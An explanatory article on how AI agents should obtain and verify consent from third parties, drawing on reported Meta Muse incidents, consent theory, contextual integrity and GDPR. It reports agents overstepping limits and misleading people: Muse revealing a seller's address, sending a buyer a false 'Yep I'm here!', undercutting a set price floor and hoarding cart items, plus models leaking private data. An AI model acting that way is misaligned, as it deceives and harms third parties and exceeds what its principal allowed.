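# How AI agents should obtain and verify consent from third parties affected by their actions

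## Who is affected when an agent acts, and what their consent does

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, filling in forms, buying things and making phone calls. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Nearly all of these actions also affect somebody else. A message has a recipient, a booking may contain a friend's details, and a call has another person on the line. People ordinarily use consent to permit things that would otherwise wrong them. An agent whose actions affect others therefore needs a way to obtain their consent and to verify that it really came from them.

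In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse, an agent Meta had launched that month, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that within a day Muse had accepted an offer for a keyboard Robb was selling, agreed to a pickup and given the buyer his home address. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was not there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse had also sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name. The times come from a message Muse sent Robb late that night, which *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes.

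Two people had reason to complain, for different reasons. Robb complained that he had not approved the disclosure of his address. But he had chosen "always allow" when he let Muse into his Marketplace account, which makes the facts less clear than the first headlines suggested. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb went through the activity with Meta and learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that letting Muse answer enquiries did not include letting it invite a buyer to his building. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said that the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Both men can be right, because the setting worked as Meta had built it and Robb did not know what he had allowed.

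Meta offered standing permissions because its executives worried that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them. A message containing a home address was sent as a lower-risk task.

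The buyer made a trip because of a deal the seller knew nothing about, then waited another eleven minutes after reading a false statement. His complaint has nothing to do with Robb's settings. Robb can permit Muse to give out his own address, but not to mislead a stranger. Robb says Meta intends to provide a clearer permission prompt, but that would not help the buyer.

### The people an agent's action reaches

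The buyer was a third party, which means anyone an agent's action affects other than its principal. A hypothetical errand, of a kind people already give agents, affects several more. Ana asks her agent to book a trip for herself and three friends, Ben, Carla and Dev. The agent reads the friends' group chat to find dates, and the chat contains a remark about Dev's health. It finds Ben's passport number in an old email to Ana and sends it to an airline. It commits Carla to a non-refundable share of the cost. Then it phones a hotel and transcribes the call. Ana wanted all of this done, but nobody has asked the other people affected.

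Ben, Carla and Dev are Ana's contacts, the people she knows and corresponds with. An agent can read what contacts wrote, write to them, or commit them to plans. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, pointed out to Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed to it. The magazine columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including text messages, without his permission. Meta answered that the feature is "entirely opt-in". Whether or not Aten had opted in, the people who texted him had no setting to control whether Muse saw their messages.

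A data subject is the person a piece of personal data is about, who may not have written it or even know it exists. Dev and Ben are both data subjects. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) opens its analysis with the well-known case of Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, which proposed names for the faces in photos and allegedly stored biometric data without consent, in breach of an Illinois law. A person's face can end up in such a system because a friend uploaded a picture.

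Counterparties are the people or organizations on the other side of a deal or negotiation, such as Robb's buyer, or the airline and hotel that Ana's agent deals with. People in a recorded conversation are another group, which includes the hotel's receptionist. The receptionist speaks for the hotel, but the voice and the words in the transcript are the receptionist's own, so the hotel's willingness to take a booking does not establish that the receptionist consents to being recorded.

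Bystanders neither deal with the agent nor appear in its data. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026) describes a test by Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, who asked Muse to put ten listings from a second-hand fashion site into a cart. The cart held each item for twenty minutes. Whenever a hold expired, Muse put the item back in the cart, which kept the listings from other shoppers for hours although Sato did not intend to buy them.

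An agent does not necessarily need consent from everyone in these groups. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, comes close to requiring it, holding that ideally any party whom an action adversely affects, or might, should consent to it. Taken literally, this would require Sato to ask every other shopper on the site for consent, which no one would expect if she were shopping without an agent. Apeiron and colleagues propose a narrower requirement, under which an agent needs consent when its action requires or affects a resource within another person's "sovereignty", meaning the body, goods and knowledge over which that person has legal or moral rights. Other shoppers have no such right to an unsold handbag. They could fairly object to an agent that hoards the stock, but the agent should then stop hoarding rather than seek their consent.

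The tighter version is the better starting point, but the difficulty is then deciding who has a right over what. Apeiron and colleagues keep their model simple by giving each resource a single owner. That assumption fails in a group chat, where whoever wrote the remark about Dev's health has some claim over it and Dev has a different one.

### What consent does, and when it counts

Consent turns taking something into borrowing it. Philosophers of law have called this consent's "moral magic" because one person's agreement removes the objection to an act that is outwardly the same. The old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (no wrong is done to someone who is willing) makes the same point. But the agreement removes only one objection to one act by one party, and most mistakes about consent come from reading it more broadly.

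Apeiron and colleagues make the limits of a consent explicit by writing it as a tuple ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩, in which G gives the consent, R receives it, t is the action, g is R's stated goal for the action, and N is the set of norms the two have agreed on. N contains at least one authorization, ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩, which lets R use the resource r to bring about the effect p while the condition c holds. This condition is c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp, so the authorization takes effect when c_det is met and ends when c_exp occurs. N normally also contains a commitment by R to pursue the stated goal, and it may contain prohibitions.

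For Ben's passport number, G is Ben and R is Ana's agent. The resource r is the number, the effect p is that the airline holds it, and the goal g is a ticket for this trip. The authorization might start when Ben confirms the dates and expire when the airline issues the ticket, with a prohibition on keeping the number afterwards. If the agent then passes the number to the hotel, the action has changed, and on this model a change in any component requires a new consent, so somebody must ask Ben again. Under this condition of specificity, Ben also hasn't consented to the airline having the number just because he once emailed it to Ana for another purpose. One of the paper's examples of a breach is a shopping site whose recommender system infers from a customer's past behaviour that she is pregnant and suggests baby goods before she has said she wants them.

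The other conditions apply to the person who agrees. Several of Singh's nine criteria concern capacity. The person must be mentally fit, meet any statutory requirement such as a minimum age, and be paying attention. An agent exchanging text messages can observe little of this. If Dev replies "sure", the agent can't tell from that word whether he read the question or answered while crossing the road.

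The list's information condition requires that the person's relevant beliefs be true and complete, and that whoever is asking has not misled them. If Carla agrees to pay a share without being told that the money is non-refundable, she has agreed to a better deal than the one the agent then makes. Robb's buyer fails the same condition more clearly, because he chose to keep waiting on the basis of something untrue.

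Voluntary consent must be free of coercion, and Singh adds that the person asking must not have power over the person being asked. An employee may find it hard to refuse a request from a manager's agent, however politely the agent words it. Singh also asks whether consent from someone desperate is right, and observes that this question is hard even to recognize within current legal thinking, which is based on what the person said.

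Finally, the person must be able to withdraw consent. Apeiron and colleagues hold that consent given through an outward act lasts until another outward act ends or changes it, unless it expires first. A parent who lends a child the car and then falls asleep is still consenting, though no longer thinking about it. The rule also protects the person who receives consent, because nobody can revoke it silently and then accuse them of a violation. An agent's builder therefore has to give Ben and Carla a way to tell the agent "no" after they have said "yes", and has to make the agent check for it.

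How much a person can achieve by withdrawing consent depends on what the agent has already done. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. His example was a credit-card history, which an agent ingests in under a second. Carla's non-refundable payment can't be taken back either, so her right to withdraw is useful only if the agent asks before it pays.

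### A state of mind or a communication

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Some hold that it is a state of mind, so Ben consents if he inwardly agrees to the airline having his number. Others hold that it is a communication, such as Ben saying yes or handing over the passport. Apeiron and colleagues adopt a hybrid view, which requires both but treats them as distinct.

Singh explains that each of the simpler views has a weakness. If consent is only a state of mind, it is hard to see how Ben's private thought gives Ana's agent a new permission. If consent is only a communication, it is hard to handle slips, such as when a person presses the wrong button and communicates agreement without actually agreeing. The two views lead to different conclusions about an example that Apeiron and colleagues take from the philosophical literature. The owner of a suitcase abandoned at an airport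 has mentally given it up but has told no one, and someone walks off with it. The taker has wronged the owner on the communicative view but not on the mental view.

Robb and Meta disagree in the same way. Robb tapped "always allow". If consent is a communication, he consented to whatever the setting covered, but if it is a state of mind, he consented only to Muse answering questions about a keyboard. Meta's answer, "No breach of privacy controls", assumes the first view, while Robb's complaint assumes the second.

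Singh borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander between wrongdoing, which is causing harm by acting without the person's consent, and culpability, which is acting without believing that the person consented. Either can occur without the other. Whoever took the suitcase had no belief about the owner's wishes and is culpable, even if the owner would not have minded. An agent that acts on a skilful forgery of Ben's "yes" wrongs Ben, even if its builders took every reasonable care.

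For an agent, the choice between the two views matters less than it first appears, because it cannot observe consent directly on either one. It can neither inspect Ben's mind nor witness his act of communication. It receives only text from an account, and must infer that the account is Ben's, that Ben and not someone holding his phone typed the reply, that he was answering the question the agent meant to ask, and that he understood it. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and the result is a false acceptance, in which the agent treats a reply as the right person's consent when it is not. The agent therefore only ever has evidence of consent, which can be strong or very weak, and a log entry reading "consent: true" does not show how strong that evidence was.

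### Notice, authentication and authorization

Three other things are easily mistaken for consent, partly because software often delivers them through the same dialog box.

Notice means telling a person what will happen without asking for agreement. If Ana's agent starts its call to the hotel by saying that it is making a transcript, the receptionist has had notice. Whether staying on the line amounts to consent may depend on whether the receptionist was free to hang up. People in computing have blurred the distinction between notice and consent for decades. Singh traces this to a doctrine of "notice and choice" that Alan Westin set out in 1967, which holds that you respect people's privacy if you tell them what information you collect and share and ask them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement. Its critics reply that people cannot work out how others will combine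 and pass on their data. They add that people accept the terms because the terms are complicated and not negotiable, which makes their acceptance poor evidence of what they agreed to.

An agent needs to know both who it is dealing with and whether that person consents. Authentication establishes only who someone is, or that they control a given account or device. If the agent sends a code to Ben's phone and Ben types it back, the agent has good reason to think it is dealing with the holder of that phone, but it still doesn't know whether Ben wants the airline to have his passport number. Just as often, an agent receives an explicit "yes, go ahead" from an unfamiliar number and doesn't know who sent it.

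Authorization is permission for a named party to do a defined thing. A person's consent can create one, as in the tuple above, but many authorizations come from somebody else. When Ana connects her agent to the group chat, she authorizes it to read the messages, and the chat service gives it access whether or not Dev consents. An agent can also exceed its authorization. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb had set a minimum price for another of his listings, and Muse suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error. Robb had stated that limit clearly and the agent went past it, whereas the agent shared the address under a permission that was wider than the principal understood. Carla's case differs from both because the money was not Ana's to commit, even if Ana authorized the booking in full knowledge of the price.

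## Deciding whether consent is needed

Carla's share of the cost is an easy case, because nobody may commit her money without asking her. Most of what Ana's agent does is harder to place. Comparing fares barely touches anyone, and messaging Ben about dates is something his friends do every week. An agent that treated all of these alike would have to ask about everything or about nothing. To tell them apart, it can work through five questions for each act it plans, separately for each person the act affects:

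1. Does the act use, change, reveal or bind something the person has a claim over? People have claims over their bodies, property, confidences, personal data and voices, and over commitments that others make in their name. Where there is no claim, the agent doesn't need consent.
2. Could this person's consent make the act acceptable? If not, the agent should neither do it nor ask.
3. Is there already a valid ground, such as an earlier consent that covers this act, a contract, a statute or an established practice? If so, the agent may act within the limits of that ground.
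4. Would it be enough to tell the person and give them a real chance to object first? If so, the agent gives notice and waits.
5. If the agent gets this far without an answer, it asks, and it treats silence as a no.

The agent will often be unsure whether Dev has a claim, or whether an old consent covers a new act. In either case it should assume that it needs to ask for consent, because if it is wrong, it will only have asked one unnecessary question.

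The third question leaves out Ana's permission because she can give it only on her own behalf. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of agents working under reduced supervision, also concludes that the consent of the person who delegates a task does not determine whether an action that affects someone else is legitimate.

### Why harm is the wrong test

Suppose the agent bids for Ana in an online auction and wins a lamp. The rival bidder is worse off, since he would otherwise have bought the lamp cheaply. But the agent didn't need his consent, because he was entitled only to a chance to buy the lamp on terms that let anyone outbid him, and he got that chance. If outbidding him required his consent, every bidder could veto every other bidder, and there could be no auction. The answer changes if the agent falsely tells him that the lamp is broken. He then has a complaint about the lie,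 even if he goes on to win.

An act can also need consent even if it does no harm. Suppose the agent finds Ben's airline password in an old email and logs in to see whether he has enough points for an upgrade. It changes nothing, and Ben never finds out. He has lost nothing, but who goes into his account is his decision, and the agent took that decision away from him by logging in.

Someone who thinks that only harm matters will disagree with this, and say that rules against snooping exist because snooping often causes harm. This disagreement makes little practical difference to an agent, because it rarely knows enough about Ben to tell a harmless login from a harmful one. For example, the airline might flag the login as suspicious and lock him out on the morning of another flight.

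A person's claim over information also covers what a recipient can infer from it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries, which could let somebody infer that the owner's home is empty. Similarly, if Ana's agent asks the hotel for a room with a fridge for medication, it reveals something about Dev even if it quotes nothing from the chat.

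The second question is about what Singh calls consentability, the power a social system gives its members to issue particular kinds of consent. A child below the legal age lacks that power for many acts, even if they sincerely agree. More often, the problem is that someone else also has a claim. If the hotel charges per guest and Dev agrees to be left off the booking, his agreement doesn't waive the hotel's charge. Ben can let the agent use his passport number, but if he lets it phone the airline and pretend to be him, the agent is still deceiving the airline.

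### Implied, presumed and hypothetical consent

People often act without explicit consent and justify it by citing a weaker kind of consent. Three such kinds are common, and an agent's builder will find uses for all of them.

Consent is implied when a person's conduct communicates it without words. If Ana writes "send me your passport number and I'll book your flight" and Ben sends it, he has agreed to the booking, and asking him to confirm would only annoy him. People routinely rely on such inferences, which also fit the account by Apeiron and colleagues, since it requires some outward act but not particular words.

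The danger is reading agreement into conduct that had another purpose. Singh recalls John Locke, who held that government needs the consent of the governed, but also that people consent tacitly just by living in a country. Hanna Pitkin objected in the 1960s that this makes the idea of consent empty, since those who consent and those who don't end up under the same laws. A builder who argues that Dev accepted the agent by staying in the group chat is making Locke's argument. Dev may not know about the agent, and he could refuse only by leaving his friends' chat.

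A person's conduct is good evidence of consent only if they knew what was going on and could easily have behaved differently. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed nineteen high-school students about the software used in their schools, and presented the results at PrivaCI (2026), a symposium on privacy theory. Most students were comfortable with how the software shared academic data. But its use was often compulsory, so the researchers could not tell how much of that comfort was approval and how much was compliance.

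An agent presumes consent when Ben has done nothing to signal agreement, but the agent has reason to think he would say yes and treats him as agreeing until he objects. This is sensible when asking would be more trouble than the protection is worth and a mistake is easy to undo. If Ben has taken the aisle seat on his last ten flights, the agent can pick one for him. The argument against presumed consent is that a right to decide includes a right to decide out of character. The agent's prediction may also be biased, because an agent instructed to finish a booking has a motive to conclude that everybody would agree. And Ben can't object to something he hasn't heard about, so presumed consent is fair to him only if he is notified, which turns it into the fourth question of the procedure.

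Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, whether or not they would agree today. Suppose Dev collapses at the hotel and the agent tells the ambulance crew about the condition he mentioned in the chat. Nobody can ask him, and by using hypothetical consent the agent at least considers what matters to him. But Dev has not agreed to anything. His urgent need justifies the disclosure, and calling this consent adds nothing. Worse, the same reasoning can be used to override a real refusal, because a builder can always claim that a better-informed Dev would have said yes. An agent should rely on hypothetical consent only when the person can't answer in time, has not already refused, and would be the one to suffer from the delay.

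A better option is often available. Apeiron and colleagues call it unsolicited consent, which a person gives by authorizing an act before anyone asks. If Carla writes in the chat that she is fine with any hotel under €80 a night, the agent has her actual consent to bookings within the limit she set.

### Contextual integrity

Under the third question, an established practice can stand in for consent. For personal information, the leading account of such practices is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum introduced to legal scholarship in 2004. The theory holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than secrecy or individual control. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) describes five parameters of every flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission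 principle, which is the social rule under which the information moves.

For Dev's remark, the sender and the subject are both Dev, the recipients are three friends, the type is health information, and the principle is confidentiality among friends. Passing the remark to the hotel would change the sender, the recipient and the principle, although the information would be the same.

The theory then prescribes two steps. The first is to compare the flow with the norms of its context. If the technology is too new to have norms, the comparison is with those of its closest older counterpart. Scholars compared search engines with public libraries, for example, where readers expect the librarian to keep their borrowing history private. A flow that departs from those norms is suspect. The second step is to ask whether it still serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the context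 itself. A search engine that shared someone's queries only to put them in touch with relevant experts might be acceptable.

This suits third parties better than a theory built on individual choice, because a norm can protect Dev even though Ana connected the agent and Dev never saw a settings page. A norm can also let the agent share information without asking, since everyone who asks a friend to book them a flight expects the airline to learn their name. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) uses the theory to explain a harm specific to systems with memory, contextual migration, in which an agent legitimately holds information in one context but does wrong by carrying it into another. Ana's agent can have good reason to read the chat for dates, but that doesn't justify recalling Dev's condition a month later while drafting her reference for his new landlord.

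Experts disagreed in 2026 about whether the theory still works for agents. Some participants in the workshop that Jenkins and colleagues describe wanted to discard it, arguing that agents don't yet operate in a space with well-defined norms, so there is nothing to compare a data flow with. Others thought the underlying intuition was sound and wanted to change how engineers apply it. The opening panel at PrivaCI three months later, which included Nissenbaum, leaned toward the second view. Panelists valued the theory for considering community norms rather than individual consent alone, but speakers repeatedly questioned whether it is sufficient for systems whose data flows change so quickly.

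One difficulty is putting the theory into practice. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls it "a distant ideal" for engineers. Existing attempts to build it into software fix the norms in advance, based on legal codes, surveys or the developers' own judgment. Laws do not always match the norms people live by, and a survey of individual preferences can miss what a community would find acceptable.

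Another problem is that agents may alter the norms they are supposed to follow. In the experiments in *Got a Secret?* (2026), language-model agents that saw other agents disclose things became more likely to treat sensitive attributes as shareable. An agent that learns what is normal by watching other agents could end up with norms very different from those of Dev's friends.

Diamantis raises a more political worry: the theory is open to interpretation at nearly every step, and well-funded companies that argue such cases repeatedly will tend to get their interpretation accepted in court. At PrivaCI, Noah Apthorpe described a related tactic, "context gaming", in which an organization shapes people's expectations until a questionable flow of information looks ordinary. A company whose agents read millions of inboxes could one day cite this as established practice.

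Given these criticisms, a builder can rely on contextual integrity to detect information flows that need consent, but should be slow to rely on it to decide that consent is unnecessary. If an agent is about to break a norm that plainly exists, such as confidentiality among friends, that is a strong reason to ask, and none of the critics gives grounds to doubt it. Where the norms are unsettled, the theory can't show that the agent may go ahead without asking.

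A model won't necessarily follow a norm it knows. For example, an agent that can explain why Dev's remark is confidential may still paste it into a form. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that extends contextual integrity to information about several people at once, cites a 2024 test, PrivacyLens, in which the frontier models of that time leaked private information in over a quarter of interactions. They also often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question about it.

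### Formal models of consent

Singh's conceptual analysis groups its criteria for valid consent under three standards taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The objective standard covers the visible, uncoerced act, the subjective standard covers the person's state of mind, and the practical standard covers the rules and the relationship between the parties. A reply can meet one standard but fail another. For example, an accidental "yes" meets the objective standard but not the subjective one.

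On this account, a breach is an act that relied on consent that failed one of the standards. Singh gives no method for detecting a breach while an agent is running. He observes that most writing on consent is about judging violations afterwards, as a court does, but an agent has to decide before it acts.

Apeiron and colleagues give algorithms for deciding whether consent is needed and for obtaining it. Before an agent R acts on a resource, a function looks up the resource's owner, G. If R is the owner, or if the norms in force already contain G's authorization for this action, R needs no further consent. Otherwise, R must approach G, state a goal and negotiate terms. If they agree, the consent becomes active. If they don't, it becomes "deferred", no norm changes, and the action stays forbidden.

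An active consent can end in four ways. It is honoured if R keeps every norm and achieves the stated goal, unrealised if it expires before R acts, open to renegotiation if either side withdraws, and violated if R breaks any norm. A monitoring algorithm checks for this by comparing the agreed norms with S, the current state of the world. R violates the authorization by acting when

S ⊭ c_det or S ⊨ c_exp,

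that is, before the starting condition is true or after the expiry condition has become true. R violates its commitment when S ⊨ p and S ⊭ g, meaning that the action has had its effect p but the promised goal g has not come about.

In the paper's Facebook example, a user lets the company scan a photo in order to suggest a tag. The company commits a violation if it stores biometric data from the photo, because the agreement never lifted the general prohibition on doing so, or if it scans the photo and then suggests no tag. Similarly, Ana's agent would breach the terms of Ben's consent by sending his passport number before he confirms the dates, or by sending it and never buying the ticket. Read literally, the second test has no deadline, so the agent would be in breach during the seconds between sending the number and receiving the ticket. A builder would have to add a deadline. The monitor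 is also limited by what it can observe. If Ben forbade the airline to keep his number, Ana's agent could not tell from S whether the airline complied.

These algorithms cover the first and third questions of the procedure. They leave the hardest part, finding the owner, to a function that the paper does not explain. They have no step where notice alone would be enough. The model had not yet been integrated into a working system or tested with users.

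Consent for the use of resources with several owners is a larger gap. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, lists consent among several parties as future work. Its example is an agent deciding whether to post a group photo when the people in it agree to different degrees. Another question in the summary, about chains of permission, is whether someone who lets an agent send invitations and lets other agents forward them has given up the right to decide who comes.

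*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) offers one way to combine several people's answers. Its principle is unanimity weighted by stakes, which holds in full when the threshold θ is 1. An institution that sets θ lower must say openly that it is relaxing the principle. The friends could sensibly choose a lower threshold for the dates of their trip, so that one person's mild preference doesn't block everyone. But they could not vote to spend Carla's money or publish Dev's diagnosis, because those do not belong to the group. The model works only where somebody can identify everyone affected and measure their stakes on a common scale, which an agent reading a group chat will struggle to do.

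Formal checking can give firm guarantees about a narrower kind of consent, one software agent's acceptance of another's usage policy. *Anumati* (2026) describes a protocol for this and uses a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states, to verify seven safety properties (bad states never occur) and two liveness properties (required states eventually occur). The protocol does not cover consent from third parties such as Dev.

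### Would asking everyone make agents useless?

Arranging a short trip for four people takes dozens of small actions. If every friend had to reply about each one, Ana could book everything faster herself, and her friends would have to keep answering a tool they never chose. Jenkins and colleagues expect that requiring explicit consent for every decision would fail, as it has with cookie banners, because people stop reading what they approve.

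The procedure settles most acts without anyone having to ask. For the rest, the agent should decide whether to notify the affected person or ask for consent based on how much is at stake for them, whether the act can be undone, and whether it would surprise them. Notice is enough when the stakes are low, the act is easy to reverse, and the person would expect it. The agent should ask when the stakes are high or the act would irreversibly affect something that belongs to the person, even if they would expect it. If a minor, reversible act would surprise them, that is also a reason to ask, because it suggests that the agent has misread the practice it was relying on.

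The agent must judge the stakes for the affected person by what the specific action contains. Muse treated a reply to a buyer as routine, as replies usually are, but this one included a home address. European law uses a similar test for human oversight rather than third-party consent. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AI Act's oversight rules require human approval only where an action's irreversibility or effect on fundamental rights would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk.

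An agent can also plan its work so that it needs to ask for less consent. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives the user's address to a provider while trying to book a restaurant. When that booking fails and the agent tries another provider, the first one still has the address. Ana's agent could check availability without giving names, hold a fare before paying, and choose a room with free cancellation. It would then need Ben's passport number only once, for one airline, and Carla would still have time to refuse the reservation when the agent told her about it.

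Some evidence suggests that good judgment about when to ask reduces the number of questions. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents on synthetic users and separates the questions a faithful agent must ask from those it should not. Across seventeen open-weight models, the more faithful ones were also less intrusive. A simple rule-based agent beat the models, and adding a checklist or a firewall did little to close the gap. This favours writing the procedure as code over leaving it to the model's discretion. However, these tests concern the agent's own user, and third parties may be harder to judge because the agent knows less about them.

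At present, agents are more likely to ask third parties too little than too much. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, all of which concern what users allow. One of their examples is a product-wide rule that lets passport details go only to recognized airlines. This would frustrate a user who prefers a specialist travel service and ignore the wishes of one who never wants to share those details. Giving each user a setting solves the problem for the user's own passport, but not for someone else's. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found clearly visible effects on third parties in thirty of the artifacts it examined, and their builders had rarely provided notice or a way to challenge the action.

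Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that where exactly to set the threshold is still an open question. They mention one approach, in which the agent learns what its user wants and asks only when it would do something the user wouldn't expect. For third parties, the agent has to go by what they would expect, and Ana's habits are a poor guide to that.

### Sorting the acts in Ana's trip

| Act | Person with a possible claim | What decides it | What the agent should do |
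|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fares and take the last cheap room | Other travellers | They have no claim to an unsold room | Go ahead |
| Give the airline Carla's name for a flight she agreed to take | Carla | Her agreement covers it, and everyone expects it | Go ahead |
| Read the group chat to find dates | Ben, Carla and Dev | They shared the dates for planning, but may not expect software to read the rest | Give notice first and read only what it needs |
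| Hold a refundable room on Ana's card | Ben, Carla and Dev | The money is Ana's and the others can still drop out | Give notice with a date for objections |
| Pass on Dev's health remark | Dev | He shared it in confidence | Leave it out, or ask Dev if the hotel really needs it |
| Send Ben's passport number to the airline | Ben | He emailed it for another purpose, and nobody can recall it once sent | Ask Ben |
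| Commit Carla to a non-refundable share | Carla | It is her money and she can't get it back | Ask Carla before paying |
| Transcribe the call to the hotel | The receptionist | The voice and words are the receptionist's own | Ask at the start, and continue without a transcript if the answer is no |
| Leave Dev off the booking to save a fee | The hotel | Dev's consent can't permit deceiving the hotel | Refuse |

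Reading the chat is the most disputable entry. The friends wrote to Ana without expecting an agent to remember the conversation and use it elsewhere. One could argue that Ana may read her own messages however she likes, and that software has sorted people's email for decades without asking the senders, although a spam filter doesn't act on what it reads. Notice is a compromise while the norm is unsettled. It is adequate only if an objection has some effect, so if Dev replies that he would rather the agent stayed out, Ana should type in the dates herself.

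The receptionist's entry is stricter than some laws require, since in many places one party to a call may record it without the other's agreement. But asking takes only a few seconds, and if the receptionist refuses, the agent can book the room just as well from brief notes.

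## Data protection law and other people's personal data

The main European law covering Ben's passport number and Dev's health remark is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018. Britain kept a similar version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both cover the processing of personal data, which includes almost anything software does with information about an identifiable living person. An agent that reads the group chat is processing the data of everyone who wrote in it and everyone they mention. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the law as presuming that data activities are illegal unless they have a sound basis. Someone, though not necessarily Ana, must therefore be able to justify what the agent does.

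### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the law's articles, gives letters and address books as examples, provided they have no connection to professional or commercial activity. Without this exemption, anyone who saved a friend's birthday would need a legal ground to do so. Arranging a holiday with three friends seems to fit the exemption well, so Ana probably has no obligations to them under the GDPR, though she may have some as a friend.

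But the EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish parish catechist had put up web pages that gave the names, jobs and hobbies of eighteen colleagues and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. She had no commercial motive, and took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them. The Court held that the exemption covers only activities in the course of private or family life, which does not include publishing personal data online to an indefinite number of people.

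*Ryneš* (2014) concerned a Czech homeowner who put a camera under his eaves after attacks on his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The recordings helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The Court stressed that the exemption covers only "purely" personal or household activity, and held that it does not cover a camera that films even part of a public space, because such a camera points outward from the household. But it added that the homeowner's wish to protect his property and family could count in his favour under the law's other rules. A person who loses the exemption therefore has to justify the processing, and may well be able to do so.

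Both judgments interpret a 1995 directive, but the GDPR repeats its exemption. Ana is in the catechist's position if she has her agent post the group's itinerary on a public page, and in the homeowner's if the agent films passers-by through her smart glasses. If the four friends are travelling for work, the exemption doesn't apply.

Neither case settles whether Ana loses the exemption just by connecting her messages to a company's agent. One could argue that she does, because the agent extracts facts about people outside her household and acts on them, but the argument that she keeps it seems stronger. The company is a single recipient rather than the public, people have long let webmail companies store their friends' emails, and Dev would still have some protection if Ana were exempt.

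Dev keeps some protection because the exemption covers Ana but not the agent's provider. Only a natural person can use it, and under the same recital the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Dev may therefore have a good claim against a provider in California, though none against Ana.

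### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties, and the agent itself is neither a controller nor a processor. The UK's regulator, the ICO, set out "early thoughts" on agents in a January 2026 report. One chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, states that agents are not legal entities and that the organisations that deploy them remain responsible and cannot blame an agent for an error. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the report explicitly states that it is not intended as "guidance", so its authority is limited.

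Suppose first that Ana's employer uses the agent to book a work trip. The employer decides to do this and chooses the tool, so it is the controller. Spain's regulator offers a useful method for everyone else in the chain. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published in February, advises organisations to begin with the roles the same companies would have if no agent were involved:

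- A service that only gives out opening hours, and cannot link the request to a person, has no role.
- A company whose language model reads the friends' messages for the employer's purpose is a processor.
- The airline decides for itself what to do with passenger data, so it is another controller.

If the model's provider then uses the messages for its own ends, such as training, it needs its own justification.

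When Ana books a holiday privately, the roles are harder to assign. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its document but notes that such use may still have legal implications. The provider seems to be acting on Ana's behalf because she chose the purpose, but it also built the software that determines which emails to open, which facts to remember about Dev and where to send them. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a case about a shop that embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website, the Court of Justice held that responsibility can differ from one operation to the next. The provider might therefore be a processor when it sends a message Ana dictated and a controller when it keeps a profile of her friends. The ICO lists the division of these roles among agent companies as a new risk. The provider of a consumer agent would be wise to assume that it is a controller for anything the user did not specifically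 ask for.

### Ben's passport number and the six lawful grounds

A controller needs a lawful ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data. The GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. None ranks above the others. In 2025 the UK added a seventh, which covers a short list of public purposes, such as preventing crime, but not tasks like booking flights.

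An organisation that starts using an AI agent does not necessarily need a new legal ground for processing personal data. In the AEPD's example, an agent takes over arranging travel from an employee. If the agent consults the same services, the data processing is the same and the existing ground still covers it. If the agent also searches everyone's old email for passport numbers, that is additional processing and needs its own ground.

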